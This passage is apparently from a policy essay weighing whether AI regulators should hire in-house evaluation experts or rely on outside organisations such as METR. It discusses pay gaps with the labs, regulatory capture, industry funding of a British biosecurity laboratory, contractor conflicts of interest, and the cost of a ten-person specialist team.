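A serious argument for keeping regulators small is that public pay cannot match what the labs offer, even with Britain's allowances, so a regulator that insists on hiring its own experts may end up with second-rate ones. Some people accept lower pay at intelligence agencies because the work is unusual and important, but frontier labs can offer interesting work and much higher salaries.

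Outside specialists can also serve several governments at once. METR works with the British institute, gives technical help to the AI Office and belongs to a research consortium set up by NIST. If each government had hired a third of METR's staff, all three teams might have been too small to do its work. METR also learns from working inside the labs, so it probably knows things about frontier models that no official does.

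In-house staff can also lose their independence. Von Knebel distinguishes influence through money and jobs from two subtler kinds: cultural capture, in which officials come to see the industry as their own group, and information capture, in which they depend on the industry for information. The evidence on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes regulators more lenient is mixed. Some American commissioners became friendlier to industry in their last year before joining it, but other studies found that companies preferred to hire tougher regulators. Long bans on joining a lab might reduce the temptation, but they would deter the people a regulator most needs to recruit.

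Public funding doesn't guarantee a regulator's or laboratory's independence if private companies fund it too. OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million of resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory could do valuable research with that help, but its managers may hesitate to offend two companies it depends on.

These are good reasons to use outsiders for much of the work, but weaker reasons to do without in-house experts. Contractors face the same temptations as officials, often sooner, because they can work for a lab and a regulator in the same year. Accenture, for instance, now evaluates Anthropic's models, and Accenture's subsidiary Intellera helped the AI Office with the Code of Practice. A regulator can manage such overlaps only if someone on its staff understands the work well enough to see where they matter.

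Regulators may need quite a small team. The AI Office's tender covers five kinds of risk. If the Office had two specialists in each who could specify, run and criticise an evaluation, it would not be helpless if one left. Ten people on the top British rate would cost £1.45 million a year in pay, a little over half the tender's annual cost. They would also need lawyers, a statistician and secure computers, but the main obstacles would be finding the ten people and giving them enough real testing to make them stay, rather than the budget.
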